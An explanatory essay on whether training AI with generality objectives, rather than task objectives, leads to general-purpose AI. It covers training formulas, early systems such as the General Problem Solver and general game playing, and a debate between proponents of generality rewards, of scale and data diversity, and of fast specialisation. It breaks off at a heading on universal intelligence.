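# Training AI for Generality Instead of Task Performance: Does It Work as a Route to General-Purpose AI?

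## What training for generality means

Training for generality means optimising an AI system to handle a wide family of problems, including problems that never appeared in its training. A training signal that rewards this ability is called a generality objective. Developers train most AI systems with a task objective instead, which rewards a high score on one task or a fixed list of tasks. For example, a chess program is trained to win at chess, and a translation program is trained to match human translations.

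AI100's *SQ5. What are the prospects for more general artificial intelligence?*, a chapter in a 2021 Stanford report, describes two goals that researchers have had since the field began: narrow systems that excel at specific tasks, and general ones with the flexibility of human intelligence. Researchers disagree about whether a general system needs a generality objective, or whether ordinary task objectives produce one once the data are varied enough and the network is large enough. The dispute is hard to follow because people use "general" for several properties, and a system can have one but lack another.

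### How an objective shapes a network

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable numbers, called weights, which determine the output it gives for each input. For example, the input might be the pixels on a screen and the output a choice of button. At the start of training, the weights are random and the outputs are useless. The training objective is a formula that turns the network's behaviour into a single number. Training software calculates whether slightly increasing each weight would raise or lower that number, moves every weight a little in the better direction, and repeats this many times.

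Training can produce abilities that are not included in its objective, provided they help with something the objective measures. The basic objective for language models, for example, rewards guessing missing words. In AI100's illustration, a sentence about how much someone enjoyed reading "your..." is missing a word, and "book" is a better guess than "bicycle". The objective contains no term for grammar or for facts about the world, but training strengthens both because they help with the guessing. An ability that doesn't help with anything the objective measures gets no such support. Much of the argument over generality objectives is about whether flexibility, like grammar, can develop without being rewarded directly.

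For systems that act, most training uses one of two signals. In reinforcement learning, an agent tries actions in an environment and receives numerical rewards, such as points in a game. It learns to maximise the return, which is the sum of future rewards, with later ones counted for less. DreamerV3, the algorithm that Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2025) describe in *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models*, multiplies a reward by 0.997 for every step of delay, so a reward a thousand steps away counts for about 5% of its original value. The algorithm has three networks: a world model that learns to predict the results of each action, including rewards; a critic that estimates the return from any given situation; and an actor that chooses the actions. The world model and actor generate imagined sequences of sixteen steps, and the critic estimates the return beyond them. The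 training update then makes an action more probable if its return exceeded the critic's estimate and less probable if it was lower.

Imitation learning trains an agent to choose the action that a recorded demonstrator chose in the same situation, so it needs no reward. The survey *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares it with reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning optimises the outcome directly, but it needs a reward designed for every game and a constant supply of new play, and the agent can over-specialise to the reward and dynamics it trained on. Demonstrations teach purposeful behaviour that an agent would find only slowly by trial and error. However, the agent also learns the demonstrators' uneven skill, and most recorded play doesn't show which buttons the player pressed. To infer the missing controls in Minecraft, an open-world building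 game, researchers on one project trained a network on a small labelled set of recordings, then used it to label a much larger body of online video.

Developers can use either reward or demonstrations to train a model on one task or on thousands, so choosing between these signals is a separate decision from whether to train for task performance or generality.

### Four objectives

Write $J_T(\theta)$ for the expected score on task $T$ of a network with weights $\theta$. "Expected" means averaged over luck, since the same agent rarely gets exactly the same result twice. The single-task objective is then

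$$\max_\theta \; J_T(\theta)$$

The objective is to find the weights with the highest expected score on task $T$. Performance on anything else affects the result only so far as it helps with $T$.

The average objective replaces the single task with a task distribution $p$, meaning a collection of tasks together with a probability for each:

$$\max_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{T \sim p}\left[\,J_T(\theta)\,\right]$$

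The formula means finding the one set of weights with the highest average score across tasks, with each task counted in proportion to its probability. It can be a task objective or a generality objective, depending only on $p$. If $p$ is a list of forty games, a large enough network can satisfy the formula with forty memorised routines. If $p$ is a generator that almost never produces the same task twice, memorised routines help little, and a high score requires doing well on tasks the network has not seen before. Someone also has to choose the probabilities, even if they choose a formula to set them, as in universal intelligence, a theoretical measure that covers all computable environments and gives simpler ones more weight.

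The practice objective scores the agent later:

$$\max_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{T \sim p}\left[\,J_T\big(U_k(\theta, T)\big)\,\right]$$

Here $U_k(\theta, T)$ stands for the agent after $k$ units of practice on $T$, where a unit may be a minute, an attempt or a worked example. The objective is to find the starting weights that lead to the highest average score after a fixed amount of practice on each sampled task. The formula does not include the score before practice. Practice may change the weights, or it may only add experience to the model's input, which researchers call in-context learning. Training a system to learn new tasks quickly is called meta-learning. In one influential version, as AI100 describes it, a network trains on a variety of tasks until a handful of examples is enough to fine-tune it (train it briefly further) for another.

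The regret objective drops averages altogether:

$$\min_\theta \; \max_{T \in S} \left[\,J^*_T - J_T(\theta)\,\right]$$

$S$ is a set of tasks, and $J^*_T$ is the best score that any permitted agent could achieve on task $T$. The gap in the brackets is the regret. The objective is to find the weights that make the largest regret over the tasks in $S$ as small as possible.

Training aims to reduce the gap to the best achievable score, rather than raise the lowest score, because no agent can do well on some tasks. If $S$ contains a lottery that no agent can beat, every agent scores badly on it, and the lowest score stays the same however good the training is. The regret on that lottery is zero, because the best achievable score is just as bad, so the lottery doesn't affect the objective. The drawback is that calculating regret requires knowing or estimating $J^*_T$, which is unknown for most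 interesting tasks.

An invented example shows how much these objectives can differ. Agent A scores 90, 10 and 10 on three tasks, while Agent B scores 40, 35 and 35. Each then gets an hour of practice on a fourth task that neither has trained on.

| Measure | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Score on task 1 alone | 90 | 40 |
| Average over tasks 1 to 3, equal weights | 36.7 | 36.7 |
| Lowest score on tasks 1 to 3 | 10 | 35 |
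| Largest regret, if 100 is achievable on every task | 90 | 65 |
| Largest regret, if the best achievable scores are 100, 40 and 40 | 30 | 60 |
| Score on task 4 after an hour's practice | 50 | 30 |

A and B tie on average only if task 1 has a probability of exactly one third. A does better if the probability is higher and B if it is lower, and examining the agents can't show what it should be. B has the better worst case, and also the smaller regret if a perfect score is possible on every task. But if tasks 2 and 3 are so noisy that no agent could score above 40, A falls only 30 points short of the best possible score on those tasks, while B falls 60 points short on task 1, so A has the smaller regret.

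A wins again on the fourth task, although it had looked like the narrower agent. Which agent is more general depends on the definition. B is more general if the word means never failing badly (at least where good scores are possible), and A is if it means learning something new. More tests of the same kind would not settle which definition to use, and anyone designing a single generality score has to choose between them. The fourth task is also weak evidence, because it is only one task with an arbitrary one-hour budget, and B could overtake A in the second hour.

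### Breadth, transfer and adaptation

Breadth is the number of different tasks that a system does well without further learning, and it depends on the threshold for doing well. At a threshold of 30, system B has a breadth of three and system A has a breadth of one. At a threshold of 50, A still has a breadth of one, but B has a breadth of zero.

Transfer is the gain on a new task that comes from training on other tasks. Measuring it requires comparing the learner with one that never trained on those other tasks. Adaptation is improvement on a new task from experience of that task, whether or not the weights change.

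A's 50 points on the fourth task could be nearly all transfer or nearly all adaptation. Suppose A scored 45 zero-shot (before any practice on the task), while B scored 5, the same as an untrained network. A's earlier training then accounts for 40 of its points, and the hour of practice added five. B's earlier training gave it no measurable head start, but it gained 25 points in the hour. The practice objective rewards the final score, so it ranks A higher even though B improved five times as much. B's earlier training may not explain its 25-point gain, either. To check, we would have to give the untrained network the same hour of practice. If it also reached 30, B's earlier training did not help on this task.

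How much the new task differs from the training tasks also matters. Luo and colleagues note that a new map in a familiar game usually keeps the controls and rules, while a new mode can change the rewards, the opponents or the rules themselves. In experiments on Atari games, old console games that serve as a standard test, agents have failed after only a change of mode. A held-out game, which researchers leave out of training and use only for testing, is a bigger change. Even then, an agent may succeed by using skills that many games share, such as navigation, with little reasoning about unfamiliar rules. A claim that learning transferred is therefore incomplete unless it specifies both the training tasks and the test tasks.

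### What carries over from task to task

Claims about general agents also differ in what the agents reuse across tasks. Luo and colleagues distinguish the learning algorithm, the trained weights and the interface, and a system can reuse any of these without reusing the others.

DreamerV3 shares the algorithm. Its tests cover more than 150 tasks in eight domains, among them Atari games, simulated robots, three-dimensional mazes and Minecraft. Reinforcement learning algorithms normally need laborious retuning for each new domain, partly because the numbers come in such different sizes: one game pays out single points and another pays thousands. Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2023), in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models*, the earlier preprint, set out how to avoid the retuning. Where large values could upset training, the networks predict a compressed version of the number $x$,

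$$\mathrm{symlog}(x) = \mathrm{sign}(x)\,\ln(|x|+1)$$

which takes 1 to about 0.7 and 1,000 to only about 6.9. The algorithm also divides large returns by their typical range, so that a single setting for how much to explore keeps its meaning from game to game. With one configuration throughout, DreamerV3 outperformed methods that specialists had built for the individual domains. In Minecraft it collected diamonds from scratch, without human data or a staged curriculum, which to its developers' knowledge no algorithm had done before.

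That is a strong result about an algorithm, though people sometimes mistake it for a result about an agent. Luo and colleagues note that DreamerV3 learns a separate model and policy (the rule that maps situations to actions) for each task, so the network that finds diamonds was not trained on any Atari game. In terms of the formulas above, DreamerV3 solves the single-task objective more than 150 times. The algorithm works across so many tasks because its developers looked for settings that stayed stable in every domain. AI100 makes the same distinction about AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat Lee Sedol at Go in 2016, noting that the method that produced it was general but the program could only play Go.

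A generalist is a single network trained for many tasks, while a specialist is trained for one. Gato, for instance, used the same trained weights to play Atari games, control robots and handle language. Sharing weights in this way shows that one network can handle the range of tasks it was trained on. Researchers have to test separately whether those weights help on an unseen game, either with or without fine-tuning.

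The interface is the easiest of the three to overlook. Cradle, an agent system for games and other software, takes in screenshots and sends out keyboard and mouse commands, whatever the program. Orak, a test suite of 12 games, connects agents through a structured software interface instead. Both make it simple to connect one agent to many games, but they give the agent different kinds of help. An interface that exposes the inventory, the legal actions or a ready-made navigation routine supplies knowledge of the game that a mouse-and-keyboard agent has to acquire for itself. An instruction such as "gather wood" carries over between games, but the agent must still recognise a tree in the new game, reach it, and find out which control chops it. Because an interface can do some of this work, two agents with the same success rate may have done very different amounts themselves.

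### Earlier attempts at generality

The General Problem Solver, the first well-known program with "general" in its name, had no training objective. Allen Newell, J. C. Shaw and Herbert Simon described it in the magazine Computers and Automation (1959). It could work on any problem that a person could state in terms of objects and operators that turn one object into another. In chess, the objects are positions and the operators are legal moves; in a proof, they are formulas and rules of inference. The program compared its current object with the goal, picked out a difference, and looked for an operator that reduces that kind of difference. If the operator did not yet apply, the program made applying it a new subgoal.

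The three authors called this means-ends analysis and illustrated it with a parent who has to get a child to nursery school. The school is some distance away, and a car reduces distance. The car needs a battery, a repair shop has batteries, and the parent can telephone the shop to ask for one. They justified the word "general" on the grounds that the problem-solving methods were separate from the subject matter, so the same methods served for symbolic logic and for trigonometric identities. People still had to supply the definitions for each subject by hand. For logic, this meant twelve operators, six kinds of difference, and a table showing which operator affected which difference.

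By the 1970s many researchers had concluded that general reasoning methods were not the way to make programs powerful. In *The Art of Artificial Intelligence*, Feigenbaum (1977) argued that an intelligent program's performance comes mainly from specialist knowledge and much less from the generality of its reasoning method. He quoted a conclusion he and his colleagues had published earlier in the decade, that "general problem-solvers are too weak" to serve as the basis for high-performance systems. Part of the evidence came from human experts, since a chess master is unlikely to be an expert algebraist as well.

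Feigenbaum's newest example was PUFF, a program that diagnosed lung disorders with 55 if-then rules taken from one specialist in under 50 hours of conversation. On 150 new cases, its diagnoses agreed with the expert's about 90 to 100% of the time, depending on the disease and how close a match was required. PUFF's builders reused the reasoning engine from MYCIN, a program for infectious diseases, after removing the rules about infections. This general component carried over quite well, but Feigenbaum argued that it contributed little until someone added knowledge to it.

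John McCarthy, another founder of the field, thought the problem of generality still needed attention of its own. In the draft of his 1971 Turing Award lecture, *Generality in Artificial Intelligence*, he granted that work on chess and theorem proving had been worthwhile, but called for an artificial intelligence able to tackle any problem a human can. He never published the lecture. In 1986 he wrote a postscript to stand in for it, also titled *Generality in Artificial Intelligence*, and judged the problem "almost as unsolved as ever". He credited the General Problem Solver with being the first system to separate goals and subgoals from the particular domain. He thought it had failed as a general solver because most problems, and most of the knowledge they require, do not reduce to transforming expressions by rules. He was also dissatisfied with expert programs such as MYCIN, which could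 infer which bacterium was making a patient ill but could not express the fact that bacteria are organisms that grow in the body.

McCarthy's own candidate for the key problem was finding a language for common-sense knowledge, so that any program could consult one shared database. He acknowledged that this was hard, since even a rule that birds can fly needs exceptions for penguins, dead birds, birds with their feet in concrete, and so on without end. He also recalled an early attempt at learning, by Friedberg, that bears more directly on training objectives. Friedberg represented behaviour as a computer program, changed the program at random and tested the result. The scheme was completely general in the sense that a program can represent any behaviour, but it learned only to move a single bit from one memory cell to another. McCarthy explained that a small change in behaviour seldom corresponds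 to a small change in the text of a program. Even a very wide space of possible behaviours is useless to a learner that has no workable way to search it.

Games then became a public test of generality. Deep Blue, the program that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, searched through possible moves and used a function to score positions, a design that *Learning to Play* (Plaat, 2020) traces back to the early days of computer chess. Human experts tailored such programs to one game. The alternative, programs that could play many games, was already called "meta-game playing" in Barney Pell's 1993 thesis, where the conference slides *IJCAI09 Tutorial* (2009) begin their history of the subject. *General Game Playing* (Genesereth, Love and Pell, 2005) announced a contest, open to all computer systems and with a $10,000 prize, for programs that could play different kinds of games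 without relying on algorithms designed in advance for any of them.

In general game playing contests, a program receives the rules at the start, written in a formal language based on logic, and must play under a time limit without human help. AAAI (2010), the scientific society behind the event, specified "previously unseen games" for the fifth contest. In *The International General Game Playing Competition*, Genesereth and Björnsson (2013) credit the series with reviving interest in general problem solving after decades of highly specialised players. The contests test breadth across games nobody has prepared for, but they provide complete rules, so a player never has to find out what a move does or what counts as winning.

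*Scalable Board Expansion within a General Game System* (Sacré, 2025) describes several of the winners, which used quite different methods. ClunePlayer, the 2005 winner, automatically derived a position-scoring function from the rules, whereas experts had written that function by hand for chess. CadiaPlayer won in 2007, 2008 and 2012 by simulating random games from the current position and favouring the moves that turned out well. WoodStock, the 2016 winner, treated the rules as a system of logical constraints to solve. In each case programmers wrote the general methods, and the program took the details of each game from its rules. The 2016 contest was the last in the series. Its successors, from 2022 on, use Ludii, a game system whose more compact language lets people describe a new board game without defining the board and the arithmetic from scratch.

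## The argument for a generality objective and the reply from scale and diversity

General game playing contests gave programmers a reason to write general methods, because a routine for one particular game was useless in games they had never seen. Supporters of generality objectives believe that neural networks need the same pressure during training. Their argument runs as follows:

1. Training strengthens whatever improves the score on its objective, and does nothing for abilities that leave the score unchanged.
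2. A network can often score well on a fixed task with shortcuts that work only on that task, and training tends to find these before it finds a general method.
3. Training on fixed tasks therefore does little for flexibility on unfamiliar problems.
4. Developers who want that flexibility have to reward it directly.

Both sides accept the first premise, which more or less describes how training works. The claim about shortcuts is empirical, and may hold for some tasks but not others. The conclusion also requires that developers can write down a reward for flexibility that a network can learn from. Even some people who want to train for generality doubt this.

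### Versions of the argument

*General General Game AI* (Togelius and Yannakakis, 2016) applied a version of the argument to researchers instead of networks. It observed that in contests for a single game, the winning programs sometimes became less sophisticated as their scores rose. In a simulated car racing contest, several early entrants relied heavily on machine learning, but in later years they lost to programs that were largely hand-written rules for racing, with some learning added. The program that won several rounds of a StarCraft contest consisted almost entirely of hand-crafted strategies for that game and was useless for anything else. In contests that covered many games, general search and learning algorithms easily beat game-specific tricks.

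The result from the many-game contests is unsurprising, since game-specific tricks can hardly win on games nobody has prepared for. The drift in the racing contest is more informative, because hand-written rules turned out to be an easier way to gain points even though nothing prevented learning programs from winning. However, people found those shortcuts by looking for them, and training, which adjusts weights automatically, may not find shortcuts as readily.

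Togelius and Yannakakis wanted methods that work across games, across users, and across tasks such as playing, designing levels and modelling players. They proposed shared benchmarks and new contests to encourage such methods, but no new training objective. *General Video Game AI* (Perez-Liebana, Samothrakis and Togelius, 2016) describes an existing contest to devise an algorithm that can play any game, including games not known in advance. *Games of Knightian Uncertainty as AGI testbeds* (2024) objects that even these contests do not produce adaptive agents (Knightian uncertainty is uncertainty too deep to express as probabilities). The agents almost always have access to an accurate model of the game, so the contests produce agents adapted to one game after another. If this is right, organisers can vary the games as much as they like and still fail to reward the adaptability they want.

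Clune (2019), in *AI-GAs*, proposed automating the creation of general AI. An AI-generating algorithm, or AI-GA, would search for network architectures, learn its own learning algorithm and generate the environments in which its agents train. His main reason is that learned systems have tended to replace hand-designed ones. In computer vision, researchers first wrote programs by hand, then designed features by hand and let a learner combine them. From about 2012 they trained the entire system from data, which worked better and applied to more tasks. Clune expects learning algorithms to be learned too. He also points to evolution as proof that a simple process can produce general intelligence, although it needed an enormous amount of computation.

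Clune nevertheless rejects the most obvious generality objective, which is to define general intelligence, measure it and train for it. Researchers haven't agreed on a definition, and he thinks the reward would fail even if they had, because it would give no guidance to a learner that starts far from the goal. In an example he borrows from Kenneth Stanley and Joel Lehman, who study search without fixed goals, breeding bacteria for their performance on IQ tests would achieve nothing because no bacterium would score better than any other. A reward can also be deceptive, so that each small improvement leads further into a dead end. Rewarding engineers for devices that heat food faster would not have produced the microwave oven, which came out of radar research.

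His alternative is open-ended learning, in which an algorithm keeps generating new problems along with agents that solve them. POET, an early example from his group, trains simulated robots on obstacle courses. When a robot does well enough on its course, POET makes a slightly altered copy of the course, perhaps with a wider gap or rougher ground. It keeps the new course only if some robot can make progress on it and it isn't too easy for any robot. A copy of the best-performing robot then starts training there. POET also moves robots between existing courses, and in many cases the transferred robot went on to do much better than the one it replaced, which had stopped improving.

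Each course has an ordinary reward for crossing it as fast as possible. No part of POET measures generality, so any generality must come from the growing variety of courses. This puts Clune closer to the other side of the dispute than his aims suggest.

Clune's evidence on whether agents become more adaptable without a fixed goal is also mixed. Novelty search, which rewards an agent only for behaving in new ways, taught agents general movement skills that transferred to new environments. It also produced compact networks, which researchers had expected to adapt easily. But the networks adapted no faster when Clune and his colleagues tested them on new tasks.

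Han, Pari and colleagues (2025), in *General Intelligence Requires Reward-based Pretraining*, blame the kind of training signal. Pretraining, the long first stage of a language model's training, normally consists of next-token prediction, or guessing the next word or piece of a word in existing text. Given a string of sums such as "5+3=8; 2+1=3", a network can reduce its errors by learning which symbols follow which, without learning to add. Han and colleagues believe such shortcuts leave the network in a local minimum, a solution that no small change improves, and that later reinforcement learning can't easily get it out. They propose starting with reinforcement learning on artificial tasks with few symbols, then moving on to language. They also propose keeping facts in a separate memory, so that a reasoning network could work on a short stretch of text at a time.

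In one experiment, models had to write simple programs in two obscure programming languages, with the rules and worked examples in the prompt. In one of the languages, which has only eight commands, GPT-4o printed a two-letter word 13% of the time when given ten examples, while o1, an OpenAI model with extensive reinforcement learning, did so 65% of the time. Neither could sort a list of five elements more than 1% of the time. The gap on the printing task fits the argument for rewards, but the models also differ in other ways, including the long chain of reasoning that o1 writes before it answers. Both date from 2024, so the scores don't show how well current models would do.

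Their second experiment used Go on a 9×9 board. One network learned only by reinforcement learning. Another first imitated games by a hundred top players, then switched to reinforcement learning with a penalty for straying from what it had imitated. The network without imitation won 66% of games against the other when the penalty was mild and 92% when it was strict. Much of the difference therefore comes from the penalty, and Han and colleagues expect that without it, and with unlimited training, both networks could reach the same level. Both networks trained only for Go, so the experiment compares two ways of pursuing a task objective and isn't evidence about whether to train for generality.

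The third experiment gives a cleaner example of a shortcut. Han and colleagues trained Qwen 1.5B, a small language model, to answer multiple-choice questions about which vectors are perpendicular. Reinforcement learning alone raised its accuracy on test questions from 89% to 93%. When they trained it on questions with the correct answers before using reinforcement learning, it reached 100% on the training questions but only 80% on the test questions. It had learned to answer without working through the steps, and reinforcement learning did not undo this.

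But the best result came from a network that was first trained by next-token prediction, the method they want to replace. They did not train a language model from scratch by reinforcement learning, which they acknowledge is still very difficult. They also accept that badly chosen artificial tasks could limit a network as much as text does.

### The reply from scale and diversity

Supporters of scale agree that training finds shortcuts. They argue that shortcuts are the easy option only while the tasks are few:

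1. Each shortcut works on a narrow group of tasks, so a network that relies on shortcuts needs more of them as its training data become more varied.
2. A general method serves many tasks at once, so it takes up little extra capacity when new tasks arrive.
3. With enough varied data, general methods therefore become the cheapest way for a large network to lower its training loss (the measure of its errors).
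4. Training then selects general methods for the same reason that it used to select shortcuts, and developers don't need a separate reward for flexibility.

Addition shows how this might work. There are 10,000 pairs of numbers from 0 to 99, and a large network could store all the answers. There are a trillion pairs from 0 to 999,999, and no ordinary training set would contain more than a tiny fraction of them. Adding digit by digit and carrying works for both ranges. A network first learns easy patterns, such as where the equals sign goes, but it still gets the digits after the sign wrong, and those errors keep adding to the loss until it learns to add.

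Varied training data favour methods that work across the variety in the data, but the training loss does not measure how those methods perform outside it. A network trained to add numbers of up to six digits may fail on seven, because a procedure that stops working after six digits has the same training loss as one that works for any length. For the reply from scale to succeed, either the data must be so varied that almost nothing useful lies outside them, or large networks must tend to learn the methods that keep working beyond the training data.

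*Just Ask for Generalization*, a blog post by Jang (2021), starts from the belief that large amounts of diverse data matter more than clever network design. On this view, progress depends on how quickly developers can feed diverse data to a large enough network. Jang thinks supervised learning, in which a network learns to match given answers, is much better at this than reinforcement learning, because an agent that learns from rewards has to try out its behaviour to estimate how good it is. Measuring a robot's success rate on one task to within a couple of percentage points can take thousands of trials, and a general-purpose robot might face millions of tasks. OpenAI's team for the game Dota needed millions of examples in each training update to reduce the noise to an acceptable level.

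Jang advises against optimising directly even for the behaviour that developers want. To get expert play, for example, they can train a network to predict the actions of both good and bad players, with the score that followed as one of its inputs. They then input a high score, and the network predicts the actions that go with it. The Decision Transformer works this way. Developers can extend the method to new tasks by training a network on many related tasks, each with a description, and then giving it the description of a task it was not trained on. He recommends ordinary language for the descriptions because people can freely combine phrases to specify something new.

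The forum post *Minimizing Loss ≠ Maximizing Intelligence* treats this indiscriminate learning as a fatal flaw. A network that learns to predict every recorded chess game learns to imitate weak players along with strong ones. The records take up several gigabytes, while the chess program Stockfish fits into three or four megabytes, so the post estimates that winning play accounts for less than a thousandth of the information. Jang cites a contrary result from AlphaStar, a StarCraft program, where imitating players of every level, with the skill level as an input, worked better than imitating experts alone. The weaker players' data were useful in at least that one game.

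Both sides appeal to *The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019). Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, concluded from seventy years of AI research that general methods that exploit computation are ultimately the most effective by a large margin. He argued that researchers keep building in human knowledge because it helps in the short term, and that they plan as if the available computation were fixed, even though it keeps getting cheaper. This is a good argument against hand-written racing rules. It is less helpful for choosing a training objective, because a network that practises before its score counts can use more computation just as well as one that predicts text. Sutton advised building in only "meta-methods" that can discover the world's complexity, and Clune cites the essay in support of learning the learning algorithm.

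*Reward is Enough* (2021), by David Silver, Satinder Singh, Doina Precup and Sutton, proposes that maximising a single reward in a rich enough environment could produce all the abilities we associate with intelligence. A squirrel that seeks only to avoid hunger still needs perception to find nuts, memory to find them again after burying them, and some understanding of other squirrels to stop them stealing its nuts. On this hypothesis, even one ordinary objective can lead to generality, provided the environment is varied enough. The paper supports the reply from scale and diversity on that point, although it agrees with Han and colleagues that the training signal should be a reward.

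Whether training produces a general agent depends on how rich the environment is, and most environments researchers have used are not rich enough. As Clune remarks, an agent that only plays Go against itself will never learn to drive or write poetry, however long it practices.

*AGI safety from first principles* (Ngo, 2020) distinguishes between task-based and generalisation-based approaches. In the task-based approach, an agent does well at many tasks because its developers optimised it for each one. In the generalisation-based approach, it can understand a new task with little or no training on that task. The same network can fit both approaches, because the distinction depends on how it became able to do a given task. A language model that plays a card game invented after its training is generalising, but if its developers then train it on a million hands, its later skill at the game is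 task-based. Supporters of scale hope to achieve generalisation-based ability with ordinary training objectives.

### What a generality objective adds to a wider distribution

Any objective that a computer can optimise is a score on some distribution of situations. This includes the practice objective, which scores an agent after $k$ units of practice. To see why, define a longer task $T'$ that consists of practising $T$ and then taking the test. Its score is

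$$J_{T'}(\theta) = J_T\big(U_k(\theta, T)\big)$$

so the practice objective is just the average objective over these longer tasks. There is no separate mathematics of generality, and the question becomes what developers should change besides the width of the distribution.

Developers can make adaptation part of the training objective. Suppose a prize is behind one of two doors, chosen at random for each task, and the agent gets five attempts per task. If the software erases the agent's memory after each attempt, no amount of training will raise its average success above 50%. If the memory lasts for all five attempts, the agent can try a door once and choose correctly on the other four, for an average of $(0.5 + 4)/5$, or 90%. Training on thousands more two-door tasks would not help the agent without memory. To improve, it needs a chance to learn during each task and a score that depends on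 that learning.

Clune describes two families of methods for this. One, which includes the algorithm MAML, calculates how the starting weights affect the result of a few steps of ordinary training, then adjusts them to make those steps more effective. The other trains a recurrent network, which carries information forward from moment to moment, to learn through changes in its internal activity while its weights stay fixed. Both require a lot of computation because every training example contains an entire episode of learning.

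Next-token prediction already rewards some adaptation, though. The later pages of a document are easier to predict for a network that has picked up the names, notation and rules on the earlier pages, so training favours in-context learning even if nobody intended it. Han and colleagues cite research that traces the ability to statistical features of language, such as the tendency of related items to appear in clusters. Because their training rewards adaptation to some degree, language models are a poor test of whether flexibility can emerge without that reward.

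Developers can also let an algorithm choose the tasks as training goes on, as POET does with obstacle courses. The choice of tasks mainly affects whether training reaches a good solution with a practical amount of compute. In principle, a fixed distribution containing all the same courses could have the same best network, but a network at the start of training learns nothing from a course on which it always fails immediately. Clune doubts that sampling tasks at random would be efficient enough, even from the right set.

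An algorithm that invents tasks also needs an objective of its own, and Clune says he does not have an answer to what it should be. Choosing tasks that are neither too hard nor too easy keeps an agent learning, but it does not ensure variety, since the tasks could all be obstacle courses.

Lastly, developers can give more weight to the worst case. If one task in 10,000 is of a certain kind, raising the agent's score on it from 0 to 100 lifts the average by only 0.01 points, so training will do little to improve it. The regret objective gives that task full weight if it is where the agent falls furthest short. This is still an average over a distribution, but one that puts all the probability on the agent's worst task and shifts when a different task becomes the worst. Collecting more data in natural proportions would not have this effect, because rare tasks would stay rare.

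So the claim that developers have to reward flexibility directly is too strong. A more defensible claim is that training on a wide range of tasks leaves gaps that these changes would fill more efficiently than adding more data.

### Fast specialisation as a third position

Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), including the deep learning pioneer Yann LeCun, reject generality as the aim in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*. They argue that humans seem general only because we don't notice what we can't do. Magnus Carlsen may be the best human chess player ever, but he is not good at chess by the standard of chess software.

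Proponents of specialization expect specialists to beat generalists because every system has finite resources. Training on several tasks at once can cause negative transfer, in which tasks compete for the same weights and performance falls. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, succeeded by concentrating on one scientific problem. Proponents also cite the no-free-lunch theorems, which concern averages over all possible problems. They consider their position compatible with the bitter lesson because, with more computation, developers will need to know less about proteins, but the system will still benefit from training specifically on proteins.

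Part of Goldfeder and colleagues' argument is hard to test. Many large models route each input to a subset of their weights, and they count this as specialisation inside the model. If a single network that handles many tasks well can be an example of specialisation, its success can't count against their thesis.

Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk have objected that this view confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence. They say the brain is general because it could learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that people have finite time and memory, so they can handle only a small fraction of all possible problems. That is true, but nobody has any use for most of those problems, and Goldfeder and colleagues' own proposal also leaves them out.

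Goldfeder and colleagues propose Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence, a system that can adapt to outperform humans at any task humans can do and to perform useful tasks they can't. They measure progress by how fast the system acquires new skills. This is the practice objective with a small $k$ and a wide range of useful tasks, so speed of adaptation is a generality objective in the ordinary sense. The specialist $U_k(\theta, T)$ can forget everything except its own task $T$, but the starting point $\theta$ has to be good for all the tasks. Goldfeder and colleagues reject breadth in the finished system. They say their definition is closest to that of the AI researcher François Chollet, who measures intelligence by how efficiently a system learns new skills, but they object to his calling this intelligence general.

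Speed of adaptation is also harder to measure than they suggest. They criticise OpenAI's definition of general AI, a system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work, saying the list of tasks to test would never stop growing. But measuring speed of adaptation also requires a list of tasks, with a target level for each, and they leave it to others to define which tasks are useful. The measurement also has to account for what the system knew at the start, since prior knowledge can be mistaken for fast learning.

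To build such a system, Goldfeder and colleagues favour self-supervised learning, in which a network learns by predicting one part of its data from another, together with world models for planning. Next-token prediction is self-supervised, but they would rather have networks predict compact summaries of a situation than individual tokens or pixels. *Minimizing Loss ≠ Maximizing Intelligence* has almost the same goal, AI that can specialise quickly, which it calls "specializable intelligence", but denies that self-supervised learning can reach it. The post suggests first training a system to learn arbitrary games, then teaching it particular "games" such as speaking English.

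### Predictions that experiments can check

Both sides expect training on more varied tasks to improve performance on new ones, so finding that it does wouldn't favour either. More useful experiments hold the tasks or the computation fixed and change something whose effect the two sides predict differently.

| Experiment | Prediction if flexibility needs its own reward | Prediction if varied data are enough |
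|---|---|---|
| Increase the number of distinct tasks, with the objective and amount of data fixed | Scores improve on close relatives of the training tasks, then level off | Beyond some level of diversity, the network stops memorising and learns a method that works on new tasks |
| Train on the same tasks, scoring one network before practice and another after it | The network scored after practice learns new tasks faster, however varied the tasks | The advantage shrinks as the tasks become more varied |
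| Compare a fixed set of tasks with tasks that an algorithm selects, using equal computation | Selected tasks lead to better performance on unfamiliar problems | A large and varied fixed set does about as well |
| Test successive self-supervised models on complex games that are new to them | Scores barely improve | Scores rise along with the models' other abilities |

Small artificial task families suit the first two experiments because the researcher knows exactly how many tasks there are and can check whether a network has learned the general rule. Generated worlds suit the comparison between fixed and selected tasks. With either, a result may depend on how the researcher built the family or the world, and may not hold for language or commercial video games.

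Researchers can test the claim that specialists win by training one network on many existing games and a separate network on each, with the same total computation, and comparing their scores. Goldfeder and colleagues would expect the specialists to score higher on their own games, while supporters of scale would expect shared training to help more as networks grow. A fairer test of fast specialisation would then give the generalist and an untrained network equal practice on a held-out game.

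*Minimizing Loss ≠ Maximizing Intelligence* makes the prediction about new games, specifying games at least as complex as chess. The prediction is difficult to test cleanly because developers now add reinforcement learning after self-supervised pretraining. If a newer model plays unfamiliar games better, the improvement could come from either stage, or from the harness (the software that supplies the model's observations, memory and controls). Researchers would have to test the same model before and after its reinforcement learning, with the same harness each time.

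A commenter on the post argued that AI systems have so much more data and computation than a person that even a far less efficient learning algorithm could overtake human knowledge. The author agreed that enough of both could make up for the inefficiency, but suspected this would be very difficult in practice. The result of any of these comparisons may therefore reverse with more data and computation, so experimenters need to compare the training methods at several scales.

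## What formal theory permits

Every objective described so far needs someone to choose the tasks and their probabilities. Some theorists have tried to avoid that choice by defining intelligence over all problems. *Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) condenses definitions from psychologists and AI researchers into one idea, the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and expresses it as a formula.

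### Universal intelligence

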